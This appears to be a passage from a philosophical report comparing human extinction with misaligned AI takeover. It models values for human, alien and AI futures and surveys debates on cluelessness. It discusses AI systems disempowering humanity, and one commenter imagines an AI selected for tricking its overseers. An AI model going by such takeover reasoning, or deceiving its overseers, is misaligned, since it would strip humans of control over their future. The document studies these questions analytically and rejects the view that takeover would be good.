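Buhler took all this as a reason to give less priority to preventing extinction and more to preventing vast amounts of suffering, but he exempted some cases of AI misalignment in a footnote. Besides stopping humans from colonizing space, a misaligned AI might take the resources itself and prevent other civilizations from arising. If grabby aliens did arrive, they might have to compromise with the AI, when otherwise they could have used the whole region as they liked.

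Blocking aliens is bad only if the AI would do less good than the aliens would. An AI that filled the region with flourishing minds before any aliens arrived would do more good there than they could. The footnote's argument therefore depends on assumptions about the AI's values as well as its power.

### Takeover and extinction

In a simple model, our region of space has value H if humans keep control, A if aliens take all of it, and M if a misaligned AI does. If humanity dies out and leaves no AI behind, aliens take a share p of the region and the rest stays empty. Extinction then leaves a value of pA and loses H − pA, while an AI takeover leaves M and loses H − M.

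If aliens are as good as humans (H = A = 1), the AI's future is worthless (M = 0), and aliens would recover two-thirds of the space (p = 2/3), then extinction loses 1/3 and takeover loses 1, so takeover is three times as bad. The table varies the values but keeps p at 2/3, and a negative loss is a gain. All the numbers are illustrative.

| H | A | M | Extinction loses | Takeover loses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
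| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.53 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 1 | −0.5 | 0.33 | 1.50 |
| 1 | −0.5 | 0 | 1.33 | 1.00 |
| −1 | −1 | 0 | −0.33 | −1.00 |
| −1 | −2 | 0 | 0.33 | −1.00 |

If control by aliens is worth 0.7 and control by the AI 0.2, takeover is 1.5 times as bad as extinction. If the AI spread suffering, the loss from takeover would exceed the value of everything humans could have achieved. If the aliens would do harm, extinction is worse than takeover by an indifferent AI, because the AI would have kept them out.

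The table shows Ana's position when H is −1. If aliens would be just as harmful as humans, she should see extinction as a gain, because aliens would reach only two-thirds of the space. She should prefer humanity to survive only if aliens would be more than 1.5 times as harmful as humans. Brauner and Grosse-Holz are right that bad aliens give her some reason to prevent extinction, but it may be too weak to change her mind.

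Whether takeover is worse than extinction depends only on whether M is less than pA. That comparison doesn't involve the value of a human future, so two people who disagree completely about our descendants could still agree on it. Grilo's question, whether takeover is bad at all, depends instead on whether M is less than H. Good aliens would therefore make extinction less bad, but they wouldn't make it any better for an AI to disempower humans.

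Two-thirds for p is close to an estimate by Lukas Finnveden. He used the self-indication assumption, which favours hypotheses on which more observers exist. On that assumption, he expected other civilizations to colonize 95% of the space we could reach before we got there. They would eventually reach about 70% of the remaining 5% if we never came. The model also assumes that whoever arrives first keeps the space, and that the AI expands. If an AI destroyed humanity and then broke down, the region would be open to aliens, and the result would be much the same as extinction.

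In *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests* (Tremlett, 2025), a written debate on the EA Forum, MacAskill distinguished human extinction from total extinction, in which no intelligent life from Earth survives. An AI that killed everyone and built its own civilization would cause the first but not the second. Only total extinction leaves the region to aliens. MacAskill put the chance of passing a point of no return towards total extinction this century at 1–5%, and another participant, finm, put the chance of it literally happening this century at much less than 1%. Andreas Mogensen, a philosopher at Oxford, thought an engineered pandemic might be the key scenario. He doubted that another species on Earth would evolve anything like human culture. That makes one of the replacements Brauner and Grosse-Holz had in mind less likely, so p depends mostly on extraterrestrials.

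### How aliens and AI might rank

In 2022 Soares compared how the future might go under humans with aligned superintelligence, humans without it, aliens, and misaligned AI. He assigned each case probabilities across seven outcomes, from "strong utopia", with at least 95% of the future's potential value, to "strong dystopia". He thought humans with aligned superintelligence would almost certainly reach a strong utopia, and gave misaligned AI about a 90% chance of producing a universe largely without conscious experience. He guessed that giving a region of the universe to a randomly chosen alien species would be far better than leaving it empty, much worse than human control, and much better than misaligned AI. He called his numbers rough and unstable.

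His main reason is that aliens evolved, as we did, so some of the same pressures may have shaped their values. He admits that a species that shares our concerns is better able to create both what we love and what we dread, and that the worst outcomes, like the best, would probably come from conscious aliens. He guesses that the overlap in values helps on balance. He also thinks it more likely than not that few advanced alien species are sentient, the condition Buhler was unsure of.

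A commenter in an EA Forum exchange about delaying AI estimated that handing the universe to aliens would keep 50–90% of the value of human control, while an AI takeover would keep 10–30%. The commenter reasoned that aliens are in roughly our position, so we should be fairly comfortable swapping places with them, though they might turn out to be sadistic or lack empathy. But if an AI seizes power, the commenter argued, its makers' attempts to give it good values have probably failed.

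The midpoints of these ranges, 0.7 for aliens and 0.2 for AI, are the values that made takeover 1.5 times as bad as extinction. At the ends of the ranges, takeover is either 2.25 times as bad (aliens at 0.9 and AI at 0.1) or almost equally bad (aliens at 0.5 and AI at 0.3).

The other person in the exchange called this ranking bizarre, because AIs learn from human data and people will try hard to align them, whereas only a loosely similar evolution pushes aliens towards our values. In reply, the first commenter imagined a system trained for the equivalent of 100 million years to predict low-quality text, and then selected for tricking its overseers. The other person answered that evolution also selects for deception and ruthlessness, so those dangers aren't special to AI. Both could be right about different AIs, and an AI that seizes control is unlikely to be typical.

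Aliens may also lose control to their own AIs. Soares guessed that a third of technologically advanced species destroy themselves this way. In his scenario where humans never build superintelligence, he gave a 50% chance that evolved aliens overpower us and a 30% chance that misaligned alien-built AI does. If our replacements are split between evolved aliens and alien-built AI in that proportion, and alien-built AI has the same value as ours, 0.2, the average value of a replacement falls from 0.7 to about 0.51. Takeover is then only about 1.2 times as bad as extinction.

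### The Existence Neutrality Hypothesis

Riché (2025) developed the case for indifference between humans and aliens in a series of posts, *Evaluating the Existence Neutrality Hypothesis*. The case combines two claims. The first, the Civ-Saturation Hypothesis, is that space-faring civilizations will claim most of the resources humanity could have used, whether or not we join them. The second, the Civ-Similarity Hypothesis, is that these civilizations would get about as much value from each unit of resources as humanity would. Together, the claims imply that little is lost if humanity never spreads through space.

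In the model's terms, the first claim makes p high and the second puts A close to H. Riché estimated that aliens would recover at least 84% of our resources and, to be slightly conservative, that they would use them 90% as well as we would. The product is about 0.76, so our extinction would lose only about a quarter of the value, whereas a takeover by an AI whose future was worth nothing would lose all of it. Stopping such an AI from spreading would be valuable even after humans had lost control, because aliens could then use the space.

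The 84% figure depends on a disputed theory of choice. Riché assumed evidential decision theory, under which you should consider what your choice indicates about other agents, including exact copies of you elsewhere in the universe. Riché accepted that the saturation claim might be largely wrong under causal decision theory, which considers only what your choice causes.

In Tremlett's symposium, Tyler John, an AI researcher and grantmaker, found saturation plausible if other agents are within reach, but did not find similarity plausible. He said he can help steer humanity towards better futures but has no such influence over aliens. Riché answered that the similarity hypothesis compares how much value civilizations can be expected to produce, not how much anyone can change it. He added that we know too little about how human or alien ancestry affects the distant future to say that the two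 differ much. Buhler later concluded from similar ignorance that nobody can judge the comparison.

John then asked whether releasing a misaligned AI would be much like letting another civilization take over. Riché said no and called it "strongly negative". Humans and aliens are both samples from the set of civilizations that might reach space, some of which will align their AIs, while a misaligned AI comes from a civilization where alignment has already failed. This supports Buhler's exemption but also limits the similarity claim. A random alien civilization might still lose control to its AI, so it is comparable to a humanity that faces the same risk, not one that has already survived it.

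MacAskill was sympathetic to the general idea but thought it could reduce the value of preventing extinction by a factor of ten at most, and Riché agreed. MacAskill also saw a problem with treating humanity as average. Suppose our future is worth V, and a common effort could raise it to V+ or lower it to V−. It seemed arbitrary to him to assume V for the aliens rather than V+ or V−. He preferred to ask whether our prospects are better or worse than those of a civilization picked at random. Riché replied that the choice hardly matters if the three values differ by less than 1%, and that larger differences might appear only for people with unusual influence, such as those who choose the values of the first superintelligent AI. That may be right for one person's effort, but MacAskill was asking about everyone's. If a common effort raised the chance of alignment from 50% to 60%, and misaligned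 futures were worth nothing, V would rise by a fifth.

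## Buhler's doubt that the comparison can be judged

Every figure in the comparison with aliens came from someone weighing a few considerations and choosing a number. Buhler reached a conclusion in much the same way in July 2023, when he argued that competition for space would leave aliens and our successors caring similarly little about suffering. By the end of 2024, he no longer thought he could say which future would be better.

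*The ‘Dog vs Cat’ cluelessness dilemma (and whether it makes sense)* (Buhler 2024) describes a billionaire who will give nearly all his wealth to either dog shelters or cat shelters. The billionaire asks an adviser which choice is better for the world, counting every effect from now on. A gift that large would change what people buy, how they live and perhaps who fights the next world war. Buhler thinks the adviser should have no view. Owen Cotton-Barratt replied that if good thinkers spent months on the question, they wouldn't end up indifferent. He guessed that switching to the better kind of shelter would be worth more than a cent but less than $100.

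In the discussion that followed, on 29 November 2024, Buhler turned to aliens. He still believed in the selection effect, other things being equal, but thought there might be opposing considerations that he had missed or could never understand. He said his credence, or degree of belief, that aliens would do better than us was "severely indeterminate/imprecise" rather than 50%. He therefore couldn't calculate the expected value of reducing existential risk unless he ignored questions like this one.

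Buhler (2025), in *An Evolutionary Argument undermining Longtermist thinking?*, gave one reason to think a civilization able to replace ours would do better than ours and one to think it would do worse. It would probably be more advanced and in many ways wiser, but it would also probably have values suited to expansion. In 2023 he had expected the pressure toward such values to shape our own descendants too, so it counts against aliens only if they have been through more of it than we will. His point is that nobody knows how to weigh these reasons.

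### Why indeterminate is not 50%

You can expect to win half your bets on a fair coin, but Buhler says we have no such expectation about a replacement civilization. Some philosophers would assign 50% anyway, under a principle of indifference by which we divide belief equally among the possibilities when we have no relevant evidence. Buhler follows the philosopher Hilary Greaves in limiting that principle to symmetrical cases. For example, moving your hand might set off a distant hurricane, but so might keeping it still, and you have no reason to think either more likely. The arguments that the world is overpopulated and the arguments that it is underpopulated aren't symmetrical in this way, because they differ in kind and have no common scale. The same is true of the reasons for and against alien control.

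The difference matters when a new consideration turns up. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a human future is worth 1 and an alien one is worth either 0.5 or 1.5. If your credence in the better alien future is q, you expect alien control to be worth 0.5 + q, so keeping humans in control gains 0.5 − q. A sure bonus of 0.1 for human control would raise that gain to 0.6 − q.

| Credence q | Gain from human control | Gain with the bonus |
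|---|---|---|
| Exactly 50% | 0 | +0.1 |
| 45% to 55% | −0.05 to +0.05 | +0.05 to +0.15 |
| 30% to 70% | −0.2 to +0.2 | −0.1 to +0.3 |
| 0% to 100% | −0.5 to +0.5 | −0.4 to +0.6 |

At exactly 50%, any bonus settles the matter. In the bottom row you can't narrow q at all, so the expected value of alien control runs from 0.5 to 1.5, and the bonus doesn't settle whether the gain is positive or negative. The philosopher Miriam Schoenfield calls this insensitivity to mild sweetening. The second row shows that slight imprecision isn't enough for Buhler's conclusion, which requires the range to be wide compared with any evidence we are likely to find.

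Cotton-Barratt saw imprecision as a sign that more thinking isn't worth the effort, but he didn't think it should stop anyone from acting on a guess. He imagined a bet that pays $2 if the twentieth digit of pi is even and costs $1 if it is odd. Calculating the digit would move his credence to 0 or 1, but he would happily take the bet now, expecting to gain about 50 cents. His guess is reasonable because half of the ten digits are even and we know of no reason to think an odd one is more likely. Nobody has comparable grounds for saying how often one civilization does better than another.

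### Judgment calls and evolution

On 3 March 2025 Buhler turned his doubt into an argument about longtermist beliefs in general:

1. Beliefs about which actions improve the far future depend decisively on judgment calls, meaning intuitions that the available evidence neither clearly supports nor clearly undermines.
2. Evolution has put no pressure, even indirect, against people who get these judgment calls wrong.
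3. So nobody is justified in holding anything but an agnostic view about what longtermism recommends.

Buhler supports the first premise by listing what someone must weigh to decide whether reducing existential risk is good. These factors include which animals matter, whether people will stop farming them, whether digital minds can feel, who will settle space, and how to treat considerations nobody has thought of. Two people could agree on every factor and still weigh them differently.

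A reader, OscarD, compared this with forecasting the 2024 US presidential election, where well-informed people also disagreed but didn't have to give up on forecasting. He said that if he put the chance that some project does good at 53% and another person put it at 45%, each could act on their own estimate. Buhler answered that some political forecasters have good records, presumably because sensing where a group's opinion was heading helped people survive. He said he would trust either estimate about the project no more than "a dart-throwing chimp" unless he had a reason to reject his own second premise.

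Evolution didn't select people for getting quantum physics right either, yet physicists do get it right, because experiments correct them. The argument is therefore strongest if its second premise covers every kind of correction, not just natural selection. Judgments about effects until the end of time do poorly by that standard too, since nobody can check them before acting. Another reader, Michael St. Jules, questioned whether a belief needs a record of being corrected at all, since the way things seem to us might be enough to justify it. Buhler replied that he had been assuming it isn't enough.

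Later that month, in *Optimistic Longtermism and Suspicious Judgment Calls* (2025), Buhler suggested where the intuitions might come from. Most people with a view think that reducing existential risk is good in the very long run. They may have judged correctly, or evolution may have favoured optimism about humanity's survival because optimists had more children, whether or not they were right. In the second case, people's optimism would be poor evidence that the optimism is correct. Buhler called this argument valid but not necessarily strong.

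A commenter called Cody objected that a plausible story about evolution isn't a finding of evolutionary psychology, and that Buhler hadn't shown that optimism about the far future is heritable or that selection explains it best. Cody could just as easily invent a story in which evolution favors pessimists because they notice dangers, or agnostics because they save mental effort. Cody also pointed out that many people feel neutral about creating new happy lives, which is odd if evolution made us want a larger future.

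Buhler replied that the intuitions of people who don't think about the far future are irrelevant, because he was asking why most of those who do think about it favour survival and growth. He found it hard to believe that "save humanity and increase population size" is no better for reproduction than its opposite. Cody answered that even this depends on circumstances, since optimists busy preventing extinction might start fewer families.

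Cody is right that Buhler has no evidence for this particular bias. But Buhler's earlier argument requires only that nothing has made our judgment calls accurate, which could be true even if we don't have this bias.

### Considerations nobody has thought of

In the fourth post of his sequence, from October 2025, Buhler relies mainly on unawareness, which differs from ordinary uncertainty in that we can't list the possibilities involved. He thinks these probably include some that would reverse our verdict. Greaves and MacAskill had themselves given the example of medieval people trying to improve the far future, who would probably have overlooked science and might have spread Christianity by force.

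To handle unknown possibilities, Greaves and MacAskill put them all into one catch-all category and give it a probability and a value, as with any other possibility. Buhler objects that they don't say how to choose the value. Zero would be right only if the unknown goods and harms exactly balanced, and any other figure looks arbitrary.

Cotton-Barratt had already proposed a way to choose. He suggested that unknown considerations probably lean the same way as known ones, because our knowledge is a sample of what matters and we have no reason to expect it to mislead us systematically. Brian Tomasik gave the example of starting fights with strangers. Nearly every consideration we can think of counts against it, so most of those we haven't thought of probably do too.

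Buhler thinks it would be an "incredibly fortunate coincidence" if the considerations that occur to us were representative. People who already dislike fighting may notice its harms more readily, while tribal instincts may make them notice its benefits. This reply is more persuasive for alien futures than for street fights. The known considerations about fighting mostly favor one side, so a moderate bias in the sample wouldn't reverse the conclusion. The considerations about aliens are mixed, and we would learn little from even a perfectly representative sample of them.

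Buhler gives a purely hypothetical example of what could change his mind. If we discovered that civilizations destined to do more harm than good nearly always die out before industrializing, our own survival past that stage would be strong evidence that our future is good, whatever else we had failed to consider.

### Chappell's charge of general scepticism

The philosopher Richard Chappell asked Buhler whether he really meant that we should be agnostic about whether it would be good or bad for everyone to die. Chappell argued that if justified belief can't rest on judgment calls, we can't justifiably believe even in an external world, because no argument compels a determined sceptic to accept one. He thought the sensible response was to judge as well as we can.

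Buhler said he was only asking whether these judgment calls are reliable, not rejecting judgment calls in general. He also thought it unfair to speak of everyone dying, since our horror at that has little to do with the welfare of all beings over the whole future. He then imagined Alice, who favours having more people only because that view helped her ancestors reproduce. Even if she is right, he suggested, she is right only by luck.

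Chappell replied that this would discredit every philosophical belief. He argued that philosophical truths don't cause anything, so each such belief has a causal history unconnected with its truth. He added that evolution also disposed us to think pain is bad, and pain *is* bad. When Buhler asked what reason he then had to prefer his own starting points to Chappell's, Chappell said that people can have good reasons which others can't recognize, and that being right involves some luck. Both agreed that this was where they disagreed. Buhler (2025), in *A list of resources on Cluelessness*, later listed three of Chappell's earlier essays under work that makes "no actual case".

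Chappell (2026), in *Why I favor fallibilism over cluelessness*, grants that the question is very hard, but distinguishes this from the claim that nobody could reasonably form any expectation about it, however carefully they investigated. He also proposes that an action's visible value is some guide to its invisible value, so actions that look good in the short run are more likely than not to be good in the long run. On this view, nuclear war is more likely to be bad for the far future than good.

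A commenter replied by inventing "Anti-Richard", who thinks nuclear war is good because the survivors might be more peaceful or aliens with better values might replace us. The commenter asked why we should trust Richard Chappell over Anti-Richard. Chappell answered that no procedure can settle this, and that you have to compare the two positions and decide which is more credible.

Chappell also borrows a case from the philosopher Caspar Hare that bears on the sure bonus. In Hare's case, you can't rank a holiday in the Alps against one at the beach, even with $20 added to either. The tickets are in two closed bags, one of which also contains $20, and you don't know which ticket is in which bag. Hare thinks you should plainly take the bag with the money, although you know you couldn't rank the two if you looked inside. By analogy, a small known advantage could decide between futures we can't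 otherwise compare. But apart from the $20, you know the same things about each bag, whereas we know which future is human and which is alien, and have different reasons for hope and fear about each. This makes the analogy weak in a way that helps Buhler's argument.

### The critiques of August 2026

By 2026 the debate centred on Anthony DiGiovanni of the Center on Long-Term Risk, whose work Buhler recommends as the best on the subject. In *Announcing*, Tremlett and Aldred (2026) invited essays against DiGiovanni's argument that our evidence about the future is too poor to show which actions better serve the impartial good. From 17 to 23 August, the forum discussed the entries.

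DiGiovanni's conclusion applies to every real decision. When someone asked in the discussion thread *Cluelessness Critiques Week* (2026) whether he had ever taken an action he could justifiably have preferred on impartial grounds, he answered, "I think no." He allows that other moral reasons, such as honesty and compassion, can still guide us. Buhler defended similar doubts about giving to very poor people. The gift might cause farmed animals more suffering than it spares people, or slightly speed up progress and so increase the risk from AI.

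*Why complete cluelessness is counterintuitive to me* (2026), a comment from that week, argues that this goes too far. Almost any goal is easier to reach if you survive, learn more and keep resources in reserve. If we could ever become less clueless, steps towards that should be better justified than acting at random. DiGiovanni had written that reflecting on such questions might lead you to attempt something worse than you otherwise would have. The commenter accepted that this could happen but saw no reason for learning to be so much more dangerous for impartial altruists than for everyone else.

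The commenter conceded that learning can make imprecise beliefs worse. Suppose you know that a coin is fair but have no definite credence that alien control would be better than ours. A reliable informant tells you that the coin landed heads if and only if alien control would be better. Your credence in heads, which was 50%, is now as indefinite as your credence about aliens. But such cases are contrived, and they give little reason to expect ordinary research to have the same effect.

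Buhler had given a different answer in October 2025. He asked why we should think that making our descendants wiser or richer does good if we can't tell whether their existence does more good than harm. He raised the same doubt about preserving options, which improves the world only if people eventually use them well enough to outweigh any harm done in the meantime. This is a strong reply to the claim that learning is good for the universe, but a weaker one to the claim that learning helps *us* act well, because someone who doubts that our descendants will use knowledge well can still want to find out whether they will.

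Elliott Thornley argued against the claim that no impartial preference is ever justified. Suppose two probability assignments both seem reasonable. Action A is worth +10 on one and −10 on the other, B is worth −10 and +10, and C is worth −1 on both. Neither A nor B is better than C on both assignments. But tossing a coin to choose between A and B is worth 0 on both, so we can justifiably prefer the coin toss to C. If Thornley is right, we aren't completely clueless. Yet his method doesn't justify a preference between A and B, and anyone who shares Buhler's doubts would say that it doesn't justify one between human and alien control either.

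### From existential risk to AI takeover

Buhler's posts concern existential risk reduction in general. He mentions disempowerment only in passing, when he lists the chance that another civilization takes over after humanity goes extinct or "gets disempowered". Applying his doubt to Grilo's question is this report's inference, not Buhler's claim, and it doesn't follow automatically.

The loss from a takeover is H − M, the value of a human future minus the value of the AI's. Even if both values are very imprecise, the difference may have a clear sign. Suppose both values depend only on whether digital minds can feel. If they can, H is 1 and M is 0.6, and if they can't, H is 0.3 and M is 0. Someone with no definite credence would put H anywhere from 0.3 to 1 and M anywhere from 0 to 0.6. These ranges overlap, but the loss is between 0.3 and 0.4 at every credence. Ignorance about aliens may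 also matter less to this comparison, since an expanding AI would keep them out.

Someone is therefore clueless about takeover only if they can't judge the things on which human and AI control differ, such as how much AI inherits from people, whether it enjoys what it does, and whether humans would use their power well. Those questions also call for judgment, and unknown considerations might affect the answers. But researchers can study existing AI systems, which they can't do with alien civilizations.

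Even if the doubt carries over completely, it does not support the view that a takeover would be good. Buhler says that his debunking argument does not, on its own, favour pessimism about humanity's future over agnosticism. The same reasoning would undercut Grilo's guess that superintelligent AI would be good for the universe as much as it would undercut the usual belief that disempowerment would be bad.

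When a reader pressed him on paralysis in January 2026, Buhler said he leaned towards setting aside the long-term effects he can't judge and helping animals in the near term. Someone who treated an AI takeover the same way would judge it by its effects on beings alive at the time. Mass human deaths would count heavily against it, but an impartial judge would also have to consider what happened to the tens of billions of farmed animals.
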